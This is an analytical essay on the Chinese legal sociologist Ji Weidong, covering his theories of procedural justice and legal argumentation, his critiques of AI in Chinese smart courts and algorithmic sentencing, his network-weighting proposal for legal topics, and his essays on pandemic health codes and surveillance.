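# Ji Weidong on AI law, governance and ethics in China

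## Who Ji Weidong is and the legal theory he brought to AI

Ji Weidong (季卫东, born 1957) is a Chinese sociologist of law at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. For about twenty-five years he wrote on courts, procedure and constitutional government, and since 2018 he has applied the ideas from that work to artificial intelligence. His views matter in China because Chinese courts have adopted AI on a large scale. A "smart court" uses data systems and AI for tasks such as finding similar cases, drafting documents or checking judgments. In *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓（2018-2023）*, a survey of Chinese research on digital law, Song and Zhao (2024) place smart courts at the start of the field. They also repeat a description of the Chinese system as having the widest network coverage and the largest pool of data in the world. Deciding what such software may do in a courtroom requires some view of what a courtroom is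 for, and Ji had been publishing his since the early 1990s.

Ji took a law degree at Peking University in 1983, then a master's (1987) and a doctorate (1993) at Kyoto University, according to his Shanghai Jiao Tong University faculty page, *Ji Weidong*. One of his mentors at Kyoto was Yasuhei Taniguchi, who calls himself a proceduralist in an endorsement Routledge prints for the English edition of Ji's essays. According to an older biography, Coursera's *JI Weidong 季 卫东*, he started at Kobe University as an associate professor in 1990. He was a visiting scholar at Stanford Law School in 1991–92, became a full professor at Kobe in 1996, and moved to Shanghai Jiao Tong as dean of law in 2008. He stepped down as dean in 2018 and is now University Professor there, a senior post in the humanities and social sciences. His writing reflects his years in Japan and relies on Japanese legal theorists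 whom few Western readers will know.

### Procedural justice

In an early work, *社会变迁与法制* ("Social Change and the Legal System"), Ji (1993) argued that China had spent the century reforming without building the institutions a modern society needs, because the state kept distributing power and then taking it back. He called this a trap of "dynamic equilibrium". He thought China could escape it through a "legal channel" connecting individuals' choices with the country's choices about its institutions.

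Ji expected more from fair procedure than from any other part of law. In the epilogue to the enlarged Chinese edition of his essays, he says he put "The Significance of Legal Procedure" (《法律程序的意义》) first because he had an intuition that procedural justice was the key to institutional innovation in China. He adds that many readers regard it as his most representative work. His view is a theoretical proposal about how institutions could win acceptance, and it rests on argument rather than measurement.

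Procedural justice is the fairness of how someone reaches a decision, which depends on whether the judge is neutral, hears both sides and gives reasons. It is separate from the fairness of the result, and the two differ most when people disagree about values. If a court justifies its ruling by values that only one side holds, the other side has no reason to see the ruling as anything but force. But the two sides may still agree on how to decide the dispute, and a loser who had a proper hearing before a neutral judge has some reason to accept the outcome without sharing the winner's values.

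Ji sees disagreement about what makes law legitimate at the root of China's legal system. His *重新認識法律意識形態* ("A New Perspective of Legal Ideology") identifies four rival accounts of that legitimacy: natural law and the social contract, cultural tradition or national spirit, a communitarian public philosophy, and historical materialism. He finds that they conflict over individual and community, and over rights and utility, and he does not think formal legal reasoning can eliminate the conflict. He proposes acknowledging that principles compete and giving people enough room to argue for each, with fair procedure as the institution that holds the system together.

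Ji uses the term "cocoon effect", after the silkworm that shuts itself in with its own thread, for the way procedure could do this in a country where some parties are far more powerful than others. Qin (2003) explains the idea in *法學家的現實挑戰*, a commentary on legal scholars and politics. In this account, the procedure first screens out rank, so that people with very different standing outside the court enter it as formal equals. Only free exchange between them may produce the result, so nobody knows it at the start, and each side has an equal hope of winning and a reason to take part. Rules that restrain power and give extra protection to the weaker side then lead towards a fairly definite outcome that does not simply copy the balance of power outside. Qin also stresses that reformers can use this tactically under China's structure of authority, turning a political deadlock into a legal question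 to avoid a head-on clash with the people in power. In his epilogue, Ji reports some movement of this kind in the judiciary, with certain political issues becoming legal ones and then procedural ones.

In his 2019 article *人工智能时代的法律议论* ("Legal Argumentation in the Age of AI"), Ji says that the basic aim of a fair procedure is to keep out arbitrariness, whether from lawmakers, officials or judges. Neutrality, for instance, means hearing both parties equally and letting nobody judge their own case. Fairness covers equal treatment, as well as simple methods for when reasons can't settle a matter, such as splitting the difference or drawing lots.

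The weak point is the first step. A silkworm has to start spinning before a cocoon can bind it, and procedure does not bind a powerful party that can refuse to enter it or leave halfway. In *在啟蒙傳統中的新憲政論*, a review of the 2005 edition of Ji's *New Views on Constitutionalism*, Jiang complains that since the 1980s people in China have stressed the rule of law as an instrument and dropped the question of its value. This complaint applies particularly to the tactical argument for procedure, since rulers who adopt fair hearings because they help break deadlocks can abandon them once they stop being useful. Ji's own position asks for more than usefulness. In the *編後語* of the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* (二十一世紀), the editors report him as saying in a 1998 essay that the core problem of constitutional government is how to establish faith in the rule of law. For that, he argued, the legal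 system needs foundations that can survive rational criticism, and it has to tolerate dissent and tie coercion to fair procedure. These requirements leave open why a ruler would accept them.

Ji also does not think procedure is enough by itself. In its description of the English edition of the essays, Routledge lists five tensions in the modernisation of Chinese law that Ji wants to reconcile, starting with the tension between substantive and procedural justice.

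### Legal interpretation and legal argumentation

His second idea is about what happens inside the procedure, where he distinguishes legal interpretation (法律解释) from legal argumentation (法律议论). He had been working towards this distinction since a 1998 article on interpretation, in whose subtitle he promised a "third road" for practical jurisprudence. He explains the distinction most fully in the 2019 article.

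Ji takes as his model the nineteenth-century form of legal interpretation, which is a syllogism. The legal rule is the major premise, and the facts the judge finds are the minor premise. The judge checks that the facts meet the rule's conditions and draws the conclusion. If this yields exactly one right answer, the judgment's legitimacy comes from the statute, because the judge has added nothing to it.

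Deduction runs into trouble when the same rule and the same facts support more than one conclusion. American legal realists and, later, the critical legal studies movement argued that this happens all the time, because judges' preferences and politics influence how they read rules and even facts. Ji partly agrees, and thinks deduction cannot always justify a judgment. When it cannot, he finds legitimacy in argumentation, in which the parties and the judge reach a decision through an open exchange of claims, reasons and objections under fair procedure. The decision is justified because nobody has a further objection to raise. He describes this change as a move from calculating with concepts to calculating consent.

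He draws on the Japanese legal philosopher Tatsuo Inoue for the rules of this exchange. Inoue gives four features. People argue only for claims that someone disputes, and they address only those who disagree. Those who disagree must give their reasons. Either side may appeal to ideas that both already accept.

Suppose a tenant moves out of a flat and leaves one wall yellow. The lease says she must return the walls to their original colour or lose her deposit. If the case is treated as interpretation, it is settled quickly, because the landlord applies the clause to the yellow wall and keeps the money. If it is treated as argumentation, the tenant can reply that he visited in the spring, admired the wall and told her not to bother repainting it. They agree about the colour, so they don't need to argue about it. But the landlord can't just repeat the clause. He must give her a reason why his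 remark should not count, perhaps that he was only being polite or was talking about a different room. Both accept that people should generally stand by what they have told others to rely on, and the outcome will probably depend on that principle.

Many legal systems have a doctrine that stops people going back on their word, so a lawyer could say with some justification that this is still interpretation with one more rule in it. But someone has to decide whether the doctrine applies, and on Ji's account that means weighing how much the tenant would lose if the landlord could change his mind against how much the landlord would lose if he could not. Two careful judges could reach different answers, and they could not settle by syllogism which of them is right.

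Ji distinguishes this from the view that any answer is acceptable. He says everything in argumentation is open to doubt, but also to discussion and proof. He disagrees in particular with two American theorists, Ronald Dworkin and Stanley Fish. Dworkin held that the legal system, properly understood, contains a best answer, and Fish held that readers of law belong to a community that shares strategies for reading. Ji thinks both still imagine a complete world that leads to one correct solution. In his view, the meaning of rules keeps shifting as people use them, and the particular situation, the feelings of those involved and each side's story all have a place in the reasoning.

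One difficulty with his test is that people may stop objecting because they are tired, frightened or out of money rather than because they are convinced. Silence is evidence of a good decision only if everyone had a real chance to speak, so the theory of argumentation depends on the theory of procedure. Both appear in the title of Ji's 2025 book, *Procedure and Argumentation: The Essence of Modern Rule of Law*.

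He has also looked for a Chinese form of legal argumentation. In *中国式法律议论与相互承认的原理* ("Legal Argumentation and the Principle of Mutual Recognition in China"), Ji (2018) examines a guideline in which the Supreme People's Court told judges to explain their rulings better. He links traditional Chinese discourse to ideas of reciprocity and of arguing so that each side recognises the other. Sun and Lü (2020) report his conclusion in *法治话语体系构建中的法律方法研究*, a review of research on legal method published in 2018. They write that Ji thought a distinctive style of legal argumentation might gradually grow from the guideline if it made room for argumentative dialogue and competition to persuade.

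Computers handle syllogisms easily and open-ended argument badly, and it was this difference that Ji carried over to AI.

### Books, posts and documented influence

The books listed on Ji's faculty page range from general legal theory to technology. The earlier titles include *Constructing Rule of Law* (1999), *New Views on Constitutionalism* (2002), *The Significance of Legal Procedures* (2004), *Great Transformation and Rule of Law in China* (2013) and *The Road to the Rule of Law* (2014). He edited *Judicial Reform in China* (2016) and *Legal Changes in the AI Era* (2020), then wrote *Transboundary Studies in Law* (2022) and *The Order of the Metaverse* (2023). He also edited *Sociology of Law* (2023), *Computational Law and Data Ethics* (2024) and *Information and Legal Reasoning in AIoT* (2024), which covers networks that join AI to connected devices. He has published in Japanese too,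 and the Japanese Association of Sociology of Law gave one of those books, from 1999, its first prize for an outstanding work. Most of the books with AI or computing in the title are edited collections, which show that he can bring researchers together on the subject but not that they agree with him.

Ji's posts span legal sociology and computing. At Shanghai Jiao Tong University, he is president of the China Institute for Socio-Legal Studies and director of the Center for AI Governance and Law. He is also founding editor-in-chief of the *Asian Journal of Law and Society*, published in English by Cambridge University Press. The Chinese version of his faculty page, *季卫东*, also lists him as chair of the computational law branch of the China Computer Federation, the national society for computing professionals. Computational law covers the study of law with computational methods, the development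 of legal software and the legal problems that computing creates.

Ji also has a newer, international role as co-chair of the board of the Global AI Network of the United Nations University (UNU), the UN's research university. UNU's *Why AI Governance is a Marathon* (2026), a blog post on a keynote he gave in Shanghai, describes the network as a platform, launched in 2024, for different kinds of organisations to cooperate on responsible AI governance. The post notes that its views are not necessarily those of UNU or the United Nations.

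Ji's AI post closest to government is probably his consultancy to the expert committee of Shanghai's national pilot zone for AI development. None of his AI posts is evidence that he shaped a law, a regulation or a court rule. That would require a draft that changed on his advice, or an official who credited him with the change.

Citations suggest a more modest influence than Ji's titles do. Sun and Lü cite him once, for the 2018 article on argumentation. Their review has a separate part on legal AI, but it omits his article on AI and judicial power from the same year, although it cites other work from the same journal issue. Song and Zhao, whose survey covers 2018 to 2023, do not cite him and refer to other scholars on computational law. Two surveys, both in Shandong University's journal, are too few to show how widely Ji is read, but they are evidence against any claim that Chinese work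 on law and AI starts from him. Abroad, a book review by Gewirtz (2018), of Yale Law School, refers to Ji's articles on procedure and on judicial reform. Ji's own law school shares the copyright in the review, so it is weaker evidence of independent interest.

The best-documented part of Ji's network is the group who helped with the 2019 article, which came out of a major state-funded project on big data and the modernisation of trials. Ji thanks a visiting professor, Qin Yulin, and four doctoral students (Xiao Mengli, Lin Haozhou, Chen Zhaoxin and Xu Tianxi) for commenting on the draft. A fifth student, Yi Junlin, collected sources and reviewed the argument from a computer science standpoint.

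## Journal research on AI in courts and legal reasoning

In a 2018 article on AI and judicial power in the Chinese journal 东方法学, Ji argues that when software drafts a judgment, the judge and the software's engineers decide the case together, which he thinks a legal system should not allow. An English version, *The Change of Judicial Power in China*, appeared in 2021. The article consists mostly of observations and warnings, but in his 2019 article on legal argumentation, Ji proposes ways for computers to help people argue about law.

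### Who decides in a smart court

Ji's main example of overusing software is computer sentencing. In 2006, the Zichuan District Court and other courts in Shandong province began using a program to calculate criminal sentences. The Zichuan court's president argued that judges in rural and mountain areas were often poorly trained and abused their discretion, and that software would hold them to a common standard. Ji takes this defence seriously because corruption and erratic rulings had badly damaged public trust. He also connects the program to an older way of thinking found in imperial criminal codes, which fixed punishments so closely that judges had almost no choice. In 1993, he had remarked that China's ancestors might have designed sentencing software if they had had computers.

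Ji objects that such a program applies rules of the form "if these conditions hold, this result follows", and cannot properly represent the higher-level rules that determine which of several valid rules takes priority. It also ignores local circumstances. Chinese law is especially hard to formalise because statutes use words like "reasonable" without defining them, and different levels of government issue contradictory rules. A programmer who codes this material has to settle questions that the legislature left open. Ji gives reasons to expect errors but does not measure them by comparing computed sentences with ones that judges chose unaided.

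Ji accepts software that finds cases, handles files or catches omissions, but he objects to automatic drafting. In principle, judges must check the draft and use it only as a reference. Ji expects that heavy caseloads, statutory deadlines and the ordinary human tendency to take the easy way will sooner or later lead them to rely on it. He calls the result "algorithmic dictatorship" (算法独裁), in which algorithms fix outcomes in advance and nobody can effectively question them.

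Ji's best argument is about accountability. Modern legal systems give judges the final word and protect them from outside interference. In return, judges go through strict selection, hear cases in public, listen to both sides and face appeals. An engineer who shapes the judgment is subject to none of these requirements, and the judge can blame the machine. This would be a problem even if the software were very accurate.

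Ji would therefore leave decisions, discretion and the weighing of evidence to human judges, especially where the facts are difficult or relationships and emotions matter. He also wanted lawmakers, who were then revising the statutes on courts and judges, to specify who may decide a case and what judicial assistants may do. He was concerned that courts were outsourcing a huge amount of data processing, which the law did not address.

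In a 2020 editorial for the journal issue that carried the English article, Ji grants that smart courts save time and help judges treat like cases alike. Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China* offers some outside support for the first point. It summarises a survey of roughly 1,000 internet users and interviews with over 100 people seeking legal aid, from which Zhiyu Li and Benjamin Chen conclude that technology is helping courts with backlogs and giving litigants cheaper options. Such surveys are weak evidence about the quality of judgments. Many Chinese scholars share Ji's view of the technology's proper limit. Wei Bin's *法律科技的变革* (2024), for example, reviews forty years of legal technology and concludes that the technology should return to a supporting role.

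Later research suggests that judges' superiors may deserve more of the concern that Ji directed at engineers. In *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度*, Ma Changshan (2020) describes Shanghai's "206" system for criminal cases. A judge enters a draft judgment, and the system reports how far it departs from rulings in similar cases. If the judge insists on the draft, the system sends it to the head of the division for discussion. Fan Chuanming (2024), who teaches at Ji's law school, argues in *被敞视的法官* that such tools put judges under constant observation and push them towards standard rulings. By the end of 2021, according to figures Fan cites, 3,169 Chinese courts had software that could link statutes to a case, suggest similar cases and help write a report on them. Testing Ji's prediction that judges will give in would require counting how often they change a draft after a warning.

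### The paradox of algorithmic dictatorship

In the 2019 article, Ji frames the warning as a paradox in which a court that seeks complete objectivity through software ends up with complete subjectivity, hidden in a black box. Courts adopt the software to keep judges' personal views out of decisions. But it draws its questions and methods from past data, which limits in advance what the parties can argue about and how much discretion the judge has, so it removes legal argument along with the bias. The choices people made in selecting the data and writing the program now affect every case, and nobody in the courtroom can examine them.

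The argument depends on two premises. The first is that the makers' choices affect outcomes, and Ma gives a good example. The homicide evidence standards in the 206 system came mainly from 591 cases that Shanghai courts concluded between 2012 and 2016, and a different city or period might have produced different standards. The second is that nobody can challenge those choices. Whether that is true depends on the court, which could publish the standards and let the parties dispute them. The paradox is therefore a danger that courts can avoid, and Ji assumes this when he recommends leaving room for interpretation and argument.

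Ma also presents a case for the software. The 206 system's sentencing model for theft learned from 300,000 cases, so it draws on the experience of many judges, and Ma expects their individual errors to cancel out. Ji's article contains a counterargument. He says statistics can correct one judge's deviation but may preserve a bias that the whole system shares. If most judges have been too harsh on some group of defendants, averaging their sentences will not correct this.

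### Making legal argument computable

Ji asks what it would take to bring computers into legal argumentation, and starts with two obstacles.

The "frame problem", as he presents it, is that a machine without common sense cannot tell which facts matter. If a question falls outside its rules, it has to consider every possibility and never finishes. The "symbol grounding problem", which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990, is that a computer processes symbols, such as the word "wall", without any direct connection to what they mean.

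To get around these obstacles, Ji first gives the argument a fixed form. He uses a scheme by the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which breaks an argument into a claim, the facts behind it, a reason that connects the two, support for that reason and possible rebuttals, and grades how strongly the claim holds. The tenant with the yellow wall, for example, claims her deposit based on the fact that the landlord told her not to repaint. The connecting reason is that people may rely on what others tell them, which a legal doctrine supports. The landlord's rebuttal is that he meant another room. Ji treats these steps as a communication protocol, with set moves for making a claim, conceding, denying, citing a rule and withdrawing, and with rules that allocate speaking time and the burden of proof. A program could use this protocol to check whether every objection had received a reply, but this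 check would not show whether the replies were good.

To give the parties something to argue from, Ji also turns to a catalogue of legal topics, a list of accepted starting points for legal argument that helps organise reasoning in hard cases. The German jurist Gerhard Struck published one with 64 entries in 1971. They include "hear the other side", "a later law repeals an earlier one", "reliance deserves protection" and, for things that can't be divided, "draw lots". Ji suggests that basically all of them derive from eight requirements that the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller set for law, such as being public, clear, stable and possible to obey. This seems too strong. Ji's examples place only 26 of the 64 topics under Fuller's headings, and it is hard to see how "whoever takes possession first has priority" follows from any of them. Ji does admit that the list is mixed and calls his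 suggestion a subjective hypothesis.

Each topic then needs rules for its use. For the doctrine that stops people going back on their word, Ji takes five from the Japanese scholar Teiichiro Nakano. One is the comparison of losses. Under the others, the doctrine applies less strongly where a dispute especially needs an outcome that fits the actual circumstances. It applies more strongly if the person who relied on the statement would otherwise have no legal remedy, if the earlier statement stood for a long time, or if the person who made it has an improper purpose or was grossly negligent. So the tenant has a stronger case if the landlord praised the yellow wall for three years than if he did so once in a hurry. A court can use the rules to decide whether a fact strengthens or weakens the case for applying the doctrine, but they don't specify how much weight to give it.

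Value functions are meant to supply the missing quantities. Ji takes the idea from the Japanese scholar Hayato Hirata, who has worked on it with mathematicians since 2006. Hirata treats a legal value judgment as a function of two variables, the jurist and the legal environment. In civil trials, the evaluation uses four principles: fairness, impartiality, speed and economy. Each principle is scored separately, and a further calculation combines the scores, with an order of priority in case they conflict. Ji proposes multiplying each value by a weight and choosing the result with the highest total.

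Ji offers several sources for the weights. Experts could compare values in pairs, using a method by the operations researcher Thomas Saaty, or a program could count how often a principle appears in legal argument and judgments, in the mass media and in online opinion. Using the media and online opinion is an odd choice for Ji, who wants procedure to shield a case from outside pressure. The presumption of innocence matters most when the public hates the defendant, which is probably when coverage of it is least favourable. Ma objects more generally that values have no fixed ranking and judges have to balance them afresh in each case. Ji could let the weights vary with the case, but then somebody would have to make a value judgment each time to choose them.

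### Weighting six topics

Ji also finds weights by looking at how topics connect. He imagines six topics, here called A to F, with links A–C, B–C, C–D, C–E, D–E, D–F and E–F. The topics have 1, 1, 4, 3, 3 and 2 links respectively, so C ranks first.

A link to a well-connected topic should perhaps count for more than a link to an isolated one. Ji therefore borrows a method that the sociologist Phillip Bonacich developed for ranking people in social networks. Each topic's new score is the sum of its neighbours' old scores. C's neighbours are A, B, D and E, so C gets 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8. D's neighbours are C, E and F, so D gets 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. After the full round, the scores for A to F are 4, 4, 8, 9, 9 and 6. Ji repeats this until the proportions settle, then scales the scores so that the highest is 1.

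| Scaled score | A | B | C | D | E | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Link count | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| After one round | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Final, as Ji prints it | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Final, recomputed | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Ji's final score of 0.89 for C is wrong. Once the proportions have settled, another round must multiply every score by the same number, λ. Suppose C, D and E all score 1. A and B have only C as a neighbour, so each scores 1/λ. F's neighbours are D and E, so it scores 2/λ. The scores of C's neighbours then add up to 2 + 2/λ, as do those of D's and E's, so the three tie. Setting λ = 2 + 2/λ gives λ = 1 + √3, or about 2.73. A and B therefore score 0.37 and F scores 0.73, as in Ji's table. Only one set of all-positive proportions works for a connected network,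 so C must be 1.00. The 0.89 is 8/9, C's value after a single round, and was probably put in the final row by mistake.

The error affects Ji's conclusion. He uses the table to show that the two methods rank topics differently, with C falling from first place to third. In fact, C remains in first place under the second method, tied with D and E. He is still right that the second method narrows the gap between the highest and lowest scores, from 0.75 to 0.63.

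Even with the right numbers, the scores only measure how connected a topic is in a diagram that somebody drew. Ji's links stand for any logical or rhetorical relation, so a link could mean that one topic supports another or defeats it. "Equality" would presumably have links throughout Struck's catalogue, while "Nobody may judge their own case" might have very few, even though it disqualifies any judge who is also the plaintiff.

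Ji points out that James Fowler and colleagues had already used network methods on 26,681 majority opinions of the US Supreme Court from 1791 to 2005, and had checked their rankings against common sense and other measures. But their links were citations that judges had written, each from a later case to an earlier one. Ji's example demonstrates a calculation but gives no evidence about law. To provide that evidence, lawyers would first have to agree on the links between his topics, and someone would then have to compare the scores with how courts decide.

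### After large language models

Much of what Ji wrote in 2019 about AI's limits is now out of date. He described dialogue systems that reasoned very badly because they lacked common sense, and thought that fixing this would require an enormous, perhaps endless, effort to build a database of everyday knowledge. To illustrate machine perception, he described a program that classifies a large grey animal as 92% likely to be an elephant and 8% likely to be a rhinoceros. Large language models have since acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge from text, without anyone entering it fact by fact, and can discuss cases that no programmer foresaw. The symbol grounding problem, which philosophers can still debate, no longer prevents machines from drafting usable legal arguments.

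Ji's proposals have also become dated. In *法律人工智能新范式*, Yu Chengfeng (2024) distinguishes between legal AI that reasons from rules and legal AI that learns from data. Ji's catalogue and protocol mostly belong to the first kind, while language models belong to the second. However, Ji did allow for a leap in ability if machines could learn deeply from language and other data, and said that legal experts would still need to supervise them.

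Lei (2025), in *Is There Still Room for the Application of Legal Methodology*, defends a similar position on language models. He argues that these systems predict or generate text from statistical patterns in past judgments, which is not the same as reasoning or argument. He then separates what courts should want from what machines can do. On the first question, he argues that judging is an activity of giving reasons, so legal method should keep its place as long as people want judging to stay that way. On the second, he holds that algorithms cannot properly construct the facts of a case from evidence, replace creative interpretation or fill real gaps in the law.

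The claims about ability could become outdated, as Ji's did. The claim about reasons is more durable but needs refining, because a language model can write out reasons as well as a verdict. A losing party would want to know whether those reasons actually produced the result and who will answer for them if they are bad. This brings Lei's argument back to Ji's 2018 point about accountability, which did not depend on machines lacking ability.

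### Computational law, legal education and the charge of false problems

Ji classes this kind of work as computational law. He has written an article on the field's scope, 《计算法学的疆域》 ("The Domain of Computational Law"), and edited *Computational Law and Data Ethics*. The 2019 article is fairly representative of the field because in it he applies network analysis to legal topics, outlines software and raises concerns about how software affects trials.

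Shen Weixing and Liu Yun, of Tsinghua University, define computational law in *法学研究新范式* as using computational thinking on legal problems, analysing legal data and developing legal technology. They argue that computing has become a way of observing the world, and that law needs a new "paradigm" in which research moves from analysing norms towards analysing data. Ji's distinction between deduction and argumentation gives a reason for caution, because data can show what judges usually do, but the parties in a hard case are arguing about what the judge ought to do. Que Zibing (2023) writes in *计算法学的体系思考与未来展望* that the field still needs better-constructed concepts and more agreement on methods.

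Universities have treated the subject partly as a question of training. Shen's 2022 essay on why Tsinghua chose the name "computational law" appeared in a collection about educating lawyers across disciplines. Ji says little about lawyers' jobs and does not forecast how many will disappear. In the 2018 article he worries that if exchanges in court run through fixed formats, interpretation and professional education will suffer, and justice will become a game of searching and guessing. In the 2019 article, lawyers gain some new work organising legal knowledge for computers and supervising what the machines learn.

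The sharpest attack on Chinese research in this area is Liu Yanhong's *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A Critique of Anti-Intellectualism in AI Law Research", 2019). Liu accuses legal scholars of applying the AI label to ordinary machines, such as the cash dispensers China has had since 1987. She says they also invent false problems, such as whether taking apart Sophia, the robot to which Saudi Arabia gave citizenship, would be murder. She also criticizes them for offering policy advice when they should be doing careful work on legal doctrine.

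Liu neither names nor cites Ji, and she argues mainly against scholars who want to give robots legal personality or criminal liability. But her article and his 2019 one acknowledge separate state grants with the same title, on big data and trials, and hers appeared in the same issue of 东方法学 as another of his articles on AI. She also shares his concern that black boxes in court could hide the prejudices of jurists and scientists or the interests of companies.

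Ji has a good answer to most of the charge, because courts were already using the sentencing programs and drafting tools he wrote about, and his treatment of good faith in the 2019 article starts from established doctrine. He is more open to criticism for using concepts loosely. He opens the 2018 article with a genetically modified fluorescent rabbit and the Go program AlphaGo, and takes them as signs that machines will soon surpass human intelligence, although he spends much of the article on what machines can't do. In the 2019 article he cites the halting problem, Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell for every program whether it will ever stop, as a reason to keep legal discussion open. This is at best an analogy, because the proof is about computation and implies nothing about how courts should hear cases. The wider dispute continues, and Sun Jianwei (2026) reports in *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學*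 that digital law research is still often accused of being "anti-intellectual".

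## Essays on surveillance, data and algorithmic power

Ji's writing on the wider use of algorithms by governments and companies mostly interprets events that are already public. His most important essay on surveillance is *為了二十一世紀的制度範式創新* ("For a New Institutional Paradigm in the Twenty-First Century"), written in October 2020 for the thirtieth anniversary of the journal *Twenty-First Century*. Ji covers a great deal in four pages, drawing on news and social theory. He doesn't measure anything, so readers can get ideas about what to look for but can't learn how common it is.

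### Two ideas of law and one set of tools

Ji starts with two opposed ideas of what law is for. In the first, the modern rule of law developed over some three hundred years, law protects individual freedom and therefore limits the state. Legislators set out rights and duties in advance, and independent courts apply them through fair procedure and careful reasoning. People who sue to protect their own interests also help check that the law is followed, as do their lawyers, who look for violations because finding them helps their clients.

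In the Chinese Legalist tradition, an ancient school of statecraft, the state limits the power of society. It restrains the strong and hears the grievances of the weak, while layers of officials supervise one another from the top down. Ji thinks this system becomes expensive as supervisory bodies multiply and gain too much discretion. Rulers therefore leave minor cases to mediation, and rely on the parties' consent and the community's approval to make judgments legitimate. A person wronged by an official mainly has to hope that a higher official will take her side, whereas under the first idea of law she can go to court.

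Ji claims that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, countries with both kinds of law turned towards security and prevention, and their emergency measures became somewhat alike. Police in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles combined surveillance cameras, location data and AI predictions. Chinese police used 5G networks in investigations and manhunts. Ji compares preventive policing to labelling theory, the idea in criminology that people become criminals partly because others treat them as criminals. He thinks preventive policing encourages a presumption of guilt, since the police single out people who have not yet done anything.

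Ji's examples show that police forces bought similar tools, not that their legal systems converged. A suspect's chance of challenging a prediction depends on courts and defence lawyers, and his two ideas of law differ on both. He doesn't compare how an American and a Chinese suspect would fare. Cheaper cameras and phones might also explain much of the change, even without September 11.

### Health codes and "machine bureaucracy"

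Ji's main Chinese example is the health code, a coloured QR code that people had to show during the COVID-19 pandemic. *The Promise and Pitfalls of China's QR Codes as Health Certificates* (Xu, 2021) explains that software generated the colours automatically from mobile phone data, and that green meant a person was healthy and could move freely. The system combined databases from many sources and in different formats, according to *健康码* ("Health Code"), a Peking University teaching case by Zhang Ying and Ma Yingying (2023).

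Ji wrote that by October 2020 the codes in many provinces and cities had gone beyond their original purpose and time limit and had become something like a permanent digital identity system, which local governments were connecting to online public services. He called the automated monitoring behind such systems "machine bureaucracy" (機器官僚主義). This monitoring, combined with algorithms that are hard to explain and networks that are hard to predict, seemed to him to be becoming a precondition for any new legal order.

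Ji names no province and gives no count, but other writers noticed the same trend. TechNode's *China worries about health code digital quarantine* (2020) reported that many mainland commentators already expected the system to outlast the epidemic. Jiang and Zheng say in *Personal Information Protection and Privacy Policy Compliance of Health Code Apps* that China built the apps as an emergency response but planned to use them for broader public health services. Liu Deliang argues against making the codes routine in *健康码非常态非常用底线不可突破* and describes one local plan for a permanent code in graduated colours, which would have included medical records and data on smoking and drinking.

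However, the health codes did not prove permanent in the form Ji described. In December 2022, *Experts Suggest Destroying Privacy-Related Data as China Ditches Health Code* (Jin, 2022) reported that China was gradually phasing them out and that experts were urging the authorities to destroy or seal some of the private data. Ji's broader worry does not depend on the codes themselves, because a government can stop checking codes and still keep the databases, the links between them and the habit of using them. Testing this would require finding out which databases officials deleted and which they moved to other services.

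In a later article, *The Transmutation of Sovereignty* (2025), Ji looks back on three years of pandemic control and writes that red codes and pop-up warnings "electronically shackle" certain groups of people. He also describes how residents organised themselves during the Shanghai lockdown of 2022, with some arranging deliveries of daily necessities and others running the virus testing in their building. Ji concludes that state power was growing and retreating at the same time. This resembles his account of the Legalist state, which also left to society whatever it lacked the resources to supervise.

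Following the sociologist David Lyon, Ji says that people who track their own steps and blood pressure come to accept being watched as a form of care, and that fear of disease makes them even more tolerant of it. So he does not think that governments simply impose surveillance on unwilling people.

### Risk and responsibility

Ji began developing his view of such systems ten years earlier, in *風險性與法治* ("Risk and the Rule of Law"), an essay for the same journal's twentieth anniversary. He signed it as dean of his law school. In it, he defines risk as the probability that an unwanted event, under conditions people have created, will lead to an unwanted result. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck had popularised the term "risk society" for a society in which industry and technology produce dangers of this kind along with wealth.

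In Ji's account, risk sets the people who make a decision against those who suffer its consequences. It also strains a legal system built on certainty. Traditional law assigns responsibility by identifying who broke which rule, but harm from a complex system may have many causes and no obvious culprit. Ji therefore wanted lawyers to consider insurance and liability without fault. He also wanted hearings before and after decisions, protection for minority opinions, and a way to revive options that officials had rejected. He accepted that officials might have to act before consulting the rules in an emergency, but thought the law should prepare for this and allow a later review.

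The health code fits the first part of this account well, because the people who set the threshold for a red code were not the ones who had to stay at home. But Ji also expected officials facing risky decisions to do too little, for fear of blame. Officials using the codes were probably under pressure to do too much, because letting an infected person through could cause an outbreak, while confining a healthy person led to a complaint.

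The two essays are also in some tension, because Ji wanted law to pay more attention to prevention in 2010 but was worried about prevention in 2020. The positions are compatible if the law prevents harm mainly by restraining powerful decision-makers, such as a factory's owners, and is much more careful about restraining individuals for what they might do. Ji doesn't draw this distinction, and it would not settle the case of an epidemic, in which ordinary people are the source of the danger.

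### Constitutional rights and technical due process

Ji also wrote 《数据、隐私以及人工智能时代的宪法创新》 ("Data, Privacy and Constitutional Innovation in the Age of AI"). In the 2025 article, he describes privacy as the basis of all freedoms and says that AI inevitably erodes it, because developers improve their systems by collecting more data.

The health code shows why someone might look to the constitution. Private law relies heavily on consent, and nobody could meaningfully refuse a code that they needed to enter a shop. In *个人信息权的宪法（学）证成*, Zhang Xiang (2022) argues for a basic right to personal information that people can assert against the state. He thinks the law should aim to protect the free development of personality, since notice and consent are becoming less effective. But the constitution may not settle who should own data. Cheng Mai (2025) points out in *数据确权的宪法之维* that government bodies have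 their own interests in the question, and that shared constitutional values can support each of the competing positions. Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute as unconstitutional, so a constitutional right to personal information would need other institutions to enforce it.

Ji's second remedy is procedure, which he divides into legal and technical due process. Legal due process, for him, means institutions that let people argue freely and as equals, and he says a computer program is not a substitute. But software now carries out many official decisions, so procedural rules often have to be written into code to take effect. Technical due process therefore concerns the code itself. Ji asks who writes it, who controls the writers, whether anyone has to justify it beforehand or can correct it later, and what limits apply to digital surveillance. He also suggests that different AI systems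 could check one another.

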